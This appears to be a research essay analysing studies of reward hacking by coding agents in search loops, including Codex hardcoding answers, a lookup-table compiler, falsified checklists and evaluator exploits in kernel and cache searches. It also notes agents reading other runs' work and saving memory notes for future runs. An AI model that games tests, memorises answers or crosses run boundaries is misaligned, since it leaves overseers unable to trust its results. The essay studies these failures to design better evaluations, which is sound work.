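Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, swapped the model on a task they needed done for the Telegram bot they run, which helps people memorize the Quran. A program takes a rough speech-recognition transcript and must identify the verses recited and split the transcript by verse, or abstain if the recording isn't a recitation. The score is the sum of the errors in detection, splitting and abstaining, so lower is better. A program that always abstains scores 2.0.

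Three runs used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and three used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Every run began with the same blank program and instructions and was limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The agents could edit their solution but not the scoring code, and they were to keep a change only if the score improved.

The loop had two weaknesses. It scored programs on the same 258 recordings the agents were working on, and its failure report printed the correct verse ids whenever a program got them wrong.

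| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Original loop** | | |
| Mean score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Hardcoded verse ids in each program | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
| Experiments in each run | 13, 12, 13 | 30, 16, 22 |
| **Redesigned loop** | | |
| Hardcoded verse ids in each program | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Experiments in each run | 12, 7, 8 | 20, 8, 22 |
| Held-out error, detection and splitting | 0.121 | 0.085 |
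| Held-out error, with abstaining included | 0.121 | 0.251 |

On score alone, Codex won the original comparison by a factor of more than ten. All six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm, which finds the right chapter from short word sequences and then aligns the transcript with its verses. After 13 experiments, about where Claude stopped, Codex led by much less, scoring 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude's final 0.062 to 0.088. Most of Codex's later gains came from special cases. One Codex program contained a lookup that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse. Two Codex programs scored better than the official answers would have, because two of the recordings had inconsistent labels.

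Verse ids in this dataset are six-digit strings, so Askarbekuly and colleagues could count them with a script instead of a judge. The count may include a few legitimate constants, but Claude's programs contained no six-digit strings. Claude also explicitly refused to write special cases for individual recordings and described its remaining failures as "structurally unwinnable".

The lookup was a targeted proposal, since different recordings would have led to a different lookup. The search kept it because it improved the score. But the rule for keeping changes was the same for both agents and would have rewarded Claude for memorizing answers too, so the difference in what they proposed came from the agents themselves.

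### What three runs leave open

There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so a perfect separation in a predicted direction has a 1 in 20 chance of happening by luck. The estimates for each agent are even less precise, because an agent that hardcodes answers in 63 percent of its runs would still produce three clean runs in a row 5 percent of the time.

The runs may not have been independent either. All six shared one version-control database, so a later run could have looked at an earlier one. Askarbekuly and colleagues argue that this can't explain the hardcoding, because an agent that copied a clean program would have produced a clean program too. That holds for copying from Claude, but a later Codex run could have copied the hardcoding from an earlier Codex run. The agents also used different software around the model and ran on different days.

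Swapping the agent also changed the amount of search, because the agents often stopped earlier than instructed. They were supposed to stop at the limit or after about 15 experiments without improvement. Claude stopped before either condition applied, and so did Codex in two of its three runs. None of Claude's runs had more than four unsuccessful experiments, and at the reported pace, 13 experiments would have taken at most 39 minutes.

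More search gives a model more chances to find an exploit, so a model that stops early may seem less prone to exploits than it is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, in which they could cheat by finding the hidden solution. The models often played several games before first cheating. However, Codex's shortest run in the original Quran study still produced 19 hardcoded ids in only 16 experiments. The history of every run is public, so anyone could count the ids in each Codex program at experiment 13. A new comparison could require both agents to finish all 30 experiments.

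### Closing the leak in the Quran loop

For a follow-up, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed the loop in four ways. They set aside 107 recordings for a final test, removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out test, and gave each run an isolated copy of the project. They added the isolation after a Codex run had read another run's unfinished solution and Claude had twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. They discarded the affected runs and repeated them.

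Codex's programs hardcoded memorized answers in all three earlier runs but in none of the later ones, even though the model was the same and the loop was similar. The tendency to hardcode was therefore not a fixed property of the model.

Nobody can say which of the four changes was responsible. The paper's conclusion attributes the result to "one paragraph of disclosure", but its own analysis more convincingly attributes it to the whole set of changes. This matters for attribution because, if removing the printed answers was enough, Codex may have been as prone to memorizing as before and had less to copy. Telling it about the held-out test may instead have been enough to make it avoid memorizing, by making the developers' intent clear. Testing each change separately would distinguish these explanations.

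The held-out results surprised the researchers, who had expected, based on the original study, that Codex's programs would not transfer. Codex did better on detection and splitting, with an average error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. It did worse on the full score only because one of its programs mistook a non-recitation for a recitation. The test contained only two non-recitations, so the mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. Codex's average gap between training and held-out scores was 0.231, against 0.052 for Claude, but without that mistake it would have been about 0.065.

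Codex's lead is also uncertain because each agent had only three runs, and their best runs had nearly the same error, 0.079 for Codex and 0.080 for Claude. Still, Codex, which had memorized answers when it could, wrote general code at least as good as Claude's once memorizing no longer helped. An engineer who had rejected Codex for its hardcoding might have lost the better program. The best program now runs in the bot, replacing a pipeline that people had built by hand over months.

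### Other tasks change the ranking

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models gamed their metrics more than GPT models did. They first ran the original autoresearch loop with five agents. None of them cheated, even under pressure to produce strong results, so these runs could not be used to rank the models. They then built a similar loop around small prediction tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up each one's average instead of predicting it. The lookup failed on the hidden test, which had new users or devices.

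Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the shortcuts in 76 percent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 50 percent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 21 percent, but more than half of its runs never logged an experiment. Among the runs that did, its rate was 47 percent, so a model's overall rate can be low because many of its runs did little work.

The models here are earlier versions than those in the Quran study, and the exploit is of a different kind. Averaging each user's past values is a common technique in data analysis, and a model might use it without having noticed anything about the test. The judges were also told to count ordinary optimization as an exploit if it ended up fitting the public test. Some of these exploits were therefore probably blind, while the Quran study's lookup for one garbled transcript is very unlikely to have been.

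Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the software around the models explained the differences. They moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into the same coding tool and repeated about a hundred runs of each. GPT-5.4's rate went from 51 to 58 percent and Sonnet's from 71 to 67, and neither change was statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the software explains the result with the Quran recordings.

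An experiment in the appendix to *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), controlled the search more tightly by running a fixed tree search for 100 steps with each of three models, so no model could stop early. On programs for graphics chips, the public score improved but the private one didn't on 84 percent of tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, 81 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 71 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex. On contest problems the order reversed, with 33 percent for Claude, 43 for Gemini and 56 for GPT, though these figures are imprecise because there were only ten problems. The measure also counts every gain that failed to carry over to the private score, including lucky ones, so it is better evidence of overfitting than of targeting.

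### Why stronger models had smaller gaps

*SpecBench* consists of 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a user would. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, models that score higher on a general knowledge exam tended to do better, so the gaps between their visible and hidden scores were smaller. The trend is loose, since Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of model size from comparisons like this one, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

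Most of the gap came from programming mistakes rather than targeting. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. It handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups in separate pieces of code that shared no information, so queries that combined them failed. Weaker models made this mistake more often. They were worse at programming, and nothing suggests that they were more inclined to cheat.

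Deliberate exploits were rare. In one extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The model produced both programs, and the search selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

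The size of the gap also depended on the combination of model and search. Codex had its largest gap under an autoresearch-style loop, while OpenCode, a tool running mostly open-weight models, had its largest under tree search. A model that looks safer under one search may therefore not be safer under another.

### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

Models from different companies differ in data, size and training all at once. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes a closer comparison using four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, one model is the other after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning.

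Five of the eight settings used to test the models involved no coding. In one setting, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. The checking script checked only the format of the answers, so the model could pass by inventing a summary for the empty file. The settings had no outer search, so selection can't explain any difference between the models.

In all four pairs, the model with the additional training exploited the settings 32 to 170 percent more often. The average relative increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This agrees with Thaman's comparison of two related DeepSeek models.

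Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since before the training some models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach the point where they could cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

Changing the reasoning effort is a cleaner comparison than changing the model, because the model stays the same. All six models tested exploited the settings more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the exploitation. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot. More reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it can also give the model time to reconsider using it.

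### Ability and restraint

A model's exploit rate combines at least two things. Let $a$ be the chance that it comes up with a working exploit, and $u$ the chance that it submits the exploit once it has one. The rate is then

$$p = a \times u$$

Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 5 percent of its attempts and uses 80 percent of the exploits it finds. A strong model finds one in 80 percent of its attempts but uses only 5 percent of them, because it infers that the developers wouldn't want it to. Both models use an exploit in 4 percent of attempts, so swapping one for the other would not change the exploit rate. If an instruction to maximize the score by any means then led both models to use every exploit they found, the weak model's rate would rise to 5 percent and the strong model's to 80 percent.

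*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured something close to these two parts in small models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 for understanding how to exploit its evaluator, and exploited it 8 percent of the time. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score for understanding, 0.82, but exploited its evaluator 48 percent of the time, less often than the other instruction-tuned models, possibly because of its safety training.

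A model's exploit rate also depends on how much it needs the exploit. Two Claude models never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the same shortcuts available, their rates rose to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Those increases are too small to be significant on their own, but the rates of all 13 models went up. A strong model may therefore have a low exploit rate on easy tasks because it can do the work honestly, and that low rate is weak evidence that it won't cheat on hard ones.

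Changing the instructions can help separate a model's ability to cheat from its willingness to refrain. In preliminary runs by Prasad and colleagues, a Claude agent trained small models to do well on a benchmark. It cheated in none of four runs with rules against practices such as training on the test data, and in four of five runs without those rules. The time limits varied, but the agent was clearly able to cheat and mostly refrained when told to. In the main experiment, a warning against shortcuts lowered GPT-5.4's cheating rate from 62 to 38 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 79 to 73 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also found that telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating without ending it, and that describing the vulnerability in more detail reduced it further for most models.

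An engineer can therefore run each model with the usual instructions, with permission to exploit the evaluator, and with an explicit ban. The rate of exploitation with permission roughly measures the model's ability to do it. If the usual rate is high and the ban brings it close to zero, the model hadn't been told about a limit it would have followed. If the rate stays high under the ban, a clearer prompt won't be enough. Running Codex on the original Quran loop with one added sentence that forbids special cases for individual recordings would show which of these applies there.

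## Changing the search while the model stays the same

An engineer can also keep the inner model and change the loop around it. The loop supplies selection, repeated attempts and feedback, and removing one of these shows how much the exploit depended on it. Isolating one is difficult because a single change often removes two.

### Sampling without selection

The simplest change is to send the model the original task description many times and examine every reply. If 2 percent of the replies contain the exploit, the model can write it without the search, though the search may still be the reason it ends up in the final solution.

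Independent sampling removes feedback as well as selection, because the model never sees a score or an earlier attempt. To remove only selection, the loop can choose parents at random and otherwise run as usual, still showing the model their scores. Comparing this version with independent sampling measures the effect of feedback, and comparing it with the ordinary loop measures the effect of selection.

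*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* tests three evolutionary frameworks against independent sampling on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the model for both. Independent sampling produced 8,000 programs per task. An evolutionary proposal used about 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample, mostly because its prompt contained earlier programs. At equal token budgets, evolution's best score was at most 5 percent higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and framework. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23 to 28 percent higher.

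Before an audit, evolution's best score in one pairing was about five times that of sampling. The task involved scheduling 300 transactions, but the winning program had scheduled only three, and the evaluator hadn't checked for the rest. Once the audit excluded such programs, evolution's lead fell to 2 percent.

Selection clearly spread this exploit. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score. It's harder to tell whether the model needed feedback to find the exploit. The fivefold lead suggests that the independent samples contained nothing similar, but they could have missed it by chance. Programs that skipped transactions won only 3 of 120 evolutionary runs, each with 200 proposals. If the model hit on the exploit by chance once in each of those three runs, the rate was about one in 8,000 proposals, and a batch of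 8,000 independent samples would miss it 37 percent of the time.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using written rules instead of code. They took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes, and had a model propose strategies that would score well under the original rules. In one case, the goal was to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. They counted how many of the known loopholes each search method rediscovered with the same number of attempts.

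| Method | What changes between attempts | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of samples | Nothing | 53.8% |
| Repeated prompting | The prompt lists the loopholes closed so far | 42.8% |
| Evolutionary search | The model combines and alters earlier strategies | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | 61.3% |

Evolutionary search found no more of the known loopholes than a single batch of samples did. Reinforcement learning found the most, but it changes the model, so its lead can't be attributed to the search. On 20 fictional sets of rules, reinforcement learning found fewer of the planted loopholes than the single batch did, 52.1 percent against 60.6 percent.

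Liu and colleagues also asked the model directly for loopholes, but only to measure refusals, so there is no discovery rate to compare with the others. The model often refused the direct request, but it almost never refused to propose high-scoring strategies that turned out to use loopholes. A sampling test should use the loop's own prompt, because a model that refuses to explain how to cheat an evaluator may still write the exploit when asked for a higher score.

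These samples involved no selection, but any loopholes in them didn't necessarily arise by chance. Every prompt contained the rules and the scoring criteria, so the model could have found gaps in them. Some of the loopholes are also well known, such as buying a cheaper ticket to a farther city and getting off at the layover, and the model's training data probably described them.

### Replaying the prompt behind an exploit

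Independent sampling starts from the task description, but many exploits appear late in a run, when the prompt is full of earlier programs and error messages. To test a late exploit, an engineer can find the first candidate that contains it and rerun the same model many times on the exact prompt that produced that candidate.

If most of the replies contain the exploit, something in the prompt made it likely. The engineer can remove the error trace, the scores or the parent program, one at a time, to see which removal makes the exploit disappear. If hardly any replies contain it, the original exploit was probably a rare draw that the search kept.

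Pelleriti and colleagues built a tool for such replays, EvoReplay, to go with the EvoTrace dataset. They picked 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and replayed each prompt ten times. Nearly all the resulting programs ran, but almost none matched the original. The median replay reached 76 percent of the original score, so they conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible.

The 76 percent, though, is a share of the new program's score, not of its gain over the parent. If the parent had scored 75 and the new program 100, a replay scoring 76 would have recovered only 1 point of the 25-point improvement. They describe the pattern as a return to the parent, even though the replays in one of their examples earned 96 percent of the original score. We should also expect replays to fall somewhat short of the original score, because a record-setting program is usually a lucky draw.

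The 36 programs were chosen because they set records, not because they contained exploits, so the result doesn't measure how often a prompt would reproduce an exploit. A test of that should check each reply for the exploit itself, since the text will almost never match the original. Ten replays are also too few, because even if none of them contains the exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 replays, all without the exploit.

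To find the right prompt to replay, the engineer has to trace an exploit to its first appearance rather than its latest one, because the model can delete an exploit and later add it back. In a typical EvoTrace run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before.

### Shorter and longer runs

If the search is responsible for an exploit, longer runs should produce it more often. Zhao and colleagues measured this directly in an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), which is the source of the three-model comparison in the appendix to *SpecBench*. Across all its models and settings, 73.8 percent of optimizations on KernelBench's graphics-chip tasks were false gains, meaning the public score improved but the private one didn't. On ALE-Bench's contest problems,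 the figure was 46.8 percent.

The problem grew with the length of the run. After 10 steps on KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

Not all of this is gaming in the usual sense. The public score measured how fast a program ran on its own, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with the program inside it. Speeding up one small operation might make no measurable difference to training time.

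The growth fits both explanations. More steps give the search more candidates to choose from, and so more chances to keep one that only looks good. They also give the model more scores and test output to read, which might help it work out what the evaluator misses. Real improvements may also run out early, leaving mostly false ones to find.

The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the model learned during a run. A model that learns nothing and has a 3 percent chance of producing a false gain at every step would produce at least one in 26 percent of runs after 10 steps and in 95 percent after 100. The measured rise was less steep than this, so learning isn't needed to explain it. But learning isn't ruled out either, because the tasks surely differ in how easy it is to produce a false gain.

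To separate the two explanations, an engineer could run 100 steps but clear the feedback from the prompt every ten. The search would still choose among as many candidates, but the model would never see more than ten steps of feedback. If exploits were as common as in a run without clearing, the longer history wasn't needed to produce them. The engineer could also start a new run with the feedback from a long one and stop it after ten steps. If exploits appeared much sooner than usual, the model was probably using that feedback.

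The main *SpecBench* experiments include a rough test of selection at a fixed length. Two of the search strategies repeatedly improve a single program. One submits the last version, while the other, an autoresearch-style loop, keeps whichever version did best on the visible tests. Codex had its largest gap under that loop, but Claude Code's gap was about the same under both strategies. Selection can therefore widen the gap, but a large gap can also arise without it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search matters less than the model's ability.

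The earlier paper also tested interrupting the search so that the model could review the run and judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. On KernelBench, the rate of false gains fell from 78.5 to 61.5 percent when each step had a 15 percent chance of triggering a review, but the rate stayed at about 80 percent when the chance was 10 or 20 percent. On ALE-Bench, a review after every new record raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent. The drop on KernelBench may well be due to chance, since it appeared at 15 percent but at neither 10 nor 20, so these results don't tell us much about whether the model could recognize its own exploits.

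### Edit limits and scaffolds

Another option is to limit which parts of a program the model may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies three optimizers to ten problems in computer systems, such as cloud scheduling. It reports that exploits were more common and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it made small edits to a marked passage. It gives examples but no rates.

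In one example, the program had to place AI models on graphics chips with limited memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In another example, the model had to improve the routes for sending data between clouds, but full rewrites left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90 percent.

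A model that rewrites a whole file may drop a line by accident, or remove it because the line prevents a better score. Small edits prevent both, so a fall in the exploit rate doesn't show which was happening. Comparing the memory limit with a similar line that doesn't affect the score would help. If fresh rewrites lose each line 2 percent of the time, the deletions are probably accidents. If they lose the memory limit 20 percent of the time and the harmless line 2 percent, the model is probably responding to what the limit does.

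Edit limits can't prevent an exploit in code that the model is supposed to write. Some large language models consist partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and one task was to spread these evenly across a set of chips. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. Cheng and colleagues had to fix the evaluator, which now requires at least one copy of every expert.

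An engineer can also replace the whole scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its attempts. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to improve on the published results of 48 machine-learning papers. Each model worked in a standard scaffold, Modular, and in the team's own, ARG, which adds tree search, reflection on failures and better memory management.

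| Model and time limit | Gaming under Modular | Gaming under ARG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 33.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 47.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 10.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 9.4% | 0% |

The scaffold with more search had less gaming, contrary to what we'd expect if searching harder always led to more exploits. Perhaps models game the metric less when they can succeed without doing so. That would fit the results for GPT-5, which succeeded far more often under ARG, but not those for Claude, which succeeded slightly less often under ARG in the 12-hour runs and still had no detected gaming.

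Moukpe and colleagues didn't test ARG's features separately, so nobody knows which mattered. They also didn't measure how often their automated checks miss a case. Some checks look for training logs and saved models, and a scaffold that reliably produces such files might pass these checks more easily.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports another drop in gaming under a changed scaffold. A search repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold and selected the versions that earned higher grades. Later versions gamed less than earlier ones on 38 graphics-chip tests that weren't used in the selection. This experiment, too, doesn't show which rewrites reduced the gaming.

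### Hiding the evaluator

If the model learned about the flaw from the evaluator's source code or error messages, hiding them should make the exploit rarer. It's best to remove one source of information at a time, because making several changes at once would leave the cause unclear, as in the follow-up to the Quran study. The source code should go first, then error messages, results for individual test items and finally the score. The search can still use the scores to choose parents after the model stops seeing them.

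*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that feedback can lead to gaming without any selection. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays in response to comments and scores from a second copy of itself. Each draft replaced the last, so no search chose among them. Over five rounds, the second copy's scores rose well above those of human readers, whose scores fell in the last round. Pan, He and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking because it happens within the text the model is reading and doesn't change its weights.

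Some of the inflation came from what the judge had already read rather than from the essays themselves. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also statistically significant only when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. Rescoring the final essays with a fresh copy of the same model would have revealed the problem.

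McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, came closer to measuring how feedback affects the discovery of an exploit. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to show work it hadn't done. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again in the same conversation, it falsified the checklist in 2 percent of conversations. With stronger models, the rate rose from near zero to as much as 97 percent.

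Extra attempts alone can't explain the result with GPT-4o mini. With no successes in 10,000 attempts, the true success rate is very unlikely to be above 0.03 percent, and ten independent attempts would then include a success at most 0.3 percent of the time. The models are old and the task rewarded only cheating, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary loops. But feedback clearly made the exploit more likely, even without an archive or selection among rival candidates.

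Hiding feedback can also make the honest results worse. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback detail on a task of running jobs cheaply on interruptible cloud machines. The program cut costs by 7.7 percent when the model saw only the total cost, by 13.0 percent when it saw the five worst cases, and by 10.2 percent when it saw a full breakdown. They attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting, though they didn't count exploits. Hiding error messages may also lead to more programs that crash, so the exploit rate should be calculated as a share of the programs that run.

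### Crossing visibility with selection

Hiding the evaluator and turning off selection are most informative together. Suppose an engineer tests three van-planning loops, each with a different exploit available: skipping the farthest addresses, reporting distances in miles, or storing good routes for the twenty test towns. Each run makes 100 independent proposals. With selection on, the run keeps the highest-scoring program, and programs with the exploit always outscore those without it. With selection off, the engineer picks one of the 100 at random. The table gives invented figures for the share of final programs that contain the exploit.

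| Evaluator and selection | Skipped addresses | Distances in miles | Stored routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, selection off | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Hidden, selection on | 87% | 10% | 1% |
| Visible, selection off | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Visible, selection on | 87% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

The model proposes programs that skip addresses equally often whether or not it can see the evaluator, so seeing the evaluator doesn't cause those proposals. They win because the search selects them. Hiding the evaluator wouldn't help, so the engineer should add the missing check instead.

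The exploit with miles looks the same while the evaluator is visible, at 2 percent without selection and 87 percent with it. It differs only when the evaluator is hidden, where the rate in the ordinary loop drops to 10 percent. Most of these proposals depended on the model seeing the evaluator, but the exploit still needed selection to win regularly. Stored routes depend much less on the search, since the model writes them in 30 percent of its proposals once it can read the test towns.

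The tests without selection take little compute, because every proposal counts as an observation and the engineer doesn't need full runs. About 20 of a thousand proposals would report miles with the evaluator visible, compared with about 1 of a thousand with it hidden, which is enough to tell the rates apart. In a loop with many rounds, turning selection off means choosing parents at random. The engineer also has to decide whether to hide the scores along with the evaluator, since a model can sometimes infer a flaw from scores alone.

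### Moving the flaw

Hiding the evaluator shows that the model used some of the information in it, but not necessarily information about the flaw. A model that can't see the evaluator may write different code for many reasons. Replacing one flaw with another while keeping the amount of information the same tests more directly whether a proposal targets the flaw.

Suppose the engineer collects 200 proposals under each of the two van evaluators from earlier, starting from the same clean parents. The first evaluator doesn't count parcels, and the second counts them but accepts distances in any unit. The model skips addresses in 14 percent of proposals under the first and 4 percent under the second. It reports miles in 1 percent under the first and 9 percent under the second. Each exploit is more common under the evaluator that allows it, and the differences are too large to be likely by chance.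 The model skips addresses 4 percent of the time even when parcels are counted, and the other 10 percentage points depend on the missing check.

The new evaluator can also influence the model by accident. A visible line of code that counts parcels might act as a reminder that every parcel has to arrive, and the model might then stop skipping addresses by mistake. Stating this requirement in the instructions for both evaluators would make it less likely that the reminder explains a drop in skipped addresses.

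Closing a flaw without opening another is a weaker test. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 to 9 points for a database program but rose by 25 points for a C compiler. They think the compiler's extra tests had conflicting requirements that the agent couldn't meet, so the change in the gap partly reflects the harder task.

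The engineer also has to count exploits in fresh proposals rather than in the archive, because selection alone can make the archive's exploits follow the flaw. Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how selection can complicate the result. Whenever a strategy used a loophole, they added a rule against it and gave no reward to later strategies that broke the rule. In five environments where they trained the model for 100 rounds, it kept finding new loopholes. Its later strategies often worked the same way as the banned ones but obeyed the wording of the new rules.

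The model may have learned to read each rule and work around it. But training would also have favoured any compliant strategies the model produced by chance, since the others earned nothing. In repeated prompting, the model was also given the growing list of rules, but its weights stayed fixed. It found fewer of the known loopholes than a single batch of samples did, so reading the rules was evidently not enough for it to find the remaining loopholes.

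One could test whether the trained model was targeting the gaps by giving it two versions of an unfamiliar regulation, each with a different gap, and comparing the proposals it makes before any of them earns a reward.

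## Applying the tests to four documented cases

In these four cases, nobody has rerun the model with the flaw moved, so the percentages in the verdicts are judgements and could easily be off by ten points or more.

### A missing slice in a cache-eviction program

A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it reads. For a long text, this KV cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the entries for the tokens that seem least important. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate returned a list of tokens to keep, and the evaluator measured how well a model with the reduced cache did on RULER, a set of long-text tests.

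In two runs, the best program scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the model scored with its full cache. The programs were supposed to discard 88 percent of the tokens, but both kept everything. The cause was the end of one line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # intended: keep the k best tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # evolved: keep every token
```

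The function `argpartition` reorders the whole list so that the k highest-scoring tokens come last, and the slice `[-k:]` takes those k. Without the slice, a program returns every token, and the evaluator didn't check the length of the returned list. With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. An existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2 on the same test.

The slip happened again in a run of 1,500 iterations. By iteration 1073, the run had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7. At iteration 1264, a program without the slice scored 95.6 and became the best. This time the slice was missing from a function the researchers had meant to lock. Comments in the starting program marked the part that could change, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce them.

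According to the paper, the prompt contained the objective, the parent program, a few other programs from the archive and the format for edits. The paper doesn't mention the evaluator's code or error messages among these contents. It is inconsistent about whether the instructions named the editable part. According to one appendix, they included an instruction to modify that part, but according to another, the model was never told that anything was off limits. The model also received the full parent program, presumably with its comments, so it may have had some indication of which part it could edit. Such an indication matters to whether the model broke a rule, but wouldn't have revealed that nobody checked the length of the list.

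The paper also lists a length check among the rules already in force during the long run. A program that kept every token ranked first, so the check can't have been working.

### How often the slice went missing

All three slips came from a Qwen model with its reasoning turned off, so there is no written reasoning to examine. That model made 3,500 proposals across its completed runs (four of 500 and one of 1,500). The slip rate was therefore about one in 1,200, but with so few slips the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,700 to one in 400.

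If one proposal in 1,200 contains the slip, a run of 500 has about a one in three chance of containing it, and a run of 1,500 has about a 70 percent chance. Two of the four short runs and the one long run contained it, which is close to what a steady rate of accidents would produce. The rate comes from these same runs, so this isn't independent confirmation, but nothing in the pattern requires another explanation.

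The real rate is probably higher, because we know only about slips in programs that went on to lead a run. The first round of scoring removed about 88 percent of all proposals, and some of those may have lost the slice and also broken something else. Once a program that keeps everything leads the run, another such program can hardly beat it, so later slips would also go unnoticed.

The slip recurred and fitted the gap in the evaluator exactly, which is evidence of targeting. But selection would promote any program that kept all the tokens, whatever the cause, and a model that rewrites similar code thousands of times could easily delete five characters by mistake. The long run also contained another edit to locked code, which shrank a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues report no gain in score from that edit, so the model seems to have changed locked code even when it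 had nothing to exploit.

These were very likely blind proposals that the search selected (about 90 percent confidence). The exploit also held up on the full benchmark at a stricter compression setting than the search had used, so it passed the first rescoring step without any sign that the model understood it.

Poudel and colleagues recommend a reasoning model for such searches, arguing that it would be more likely to stay within an unenforced boundary. Their own runs don't show this, though it may be true. The five main runs with a reasoning model had no reported slips, but they made at most 500 proposals in total. If slips occurred at a rate of one in 1,200 proposals, 500 proposals would have about a two in three chance of containing none.

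A direct test would be easy to run, because a text search can find the missing slice without scoring. An engineer could replay prompts from these runs with two versions of the instructions. Both would require exactly k tokens, but only one would include the fact that the evaluator rejects lists of the wrong length. At about 30 seconds per proposal, 12,000 replays of each version would take about 200 hours in total and produce around ten slips per version if the estimated rate is right. If the slips were just as common when the instructions disclosed the check, they would be accidents.

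### Empty kernels in the AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported that the system's kernels were at least as fast as the standard PyTorch versions on 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks, and that a few were more than 50 times as fast.

Four days later, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation. In a correction quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, strengthened the evaluator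 and promised revised results.

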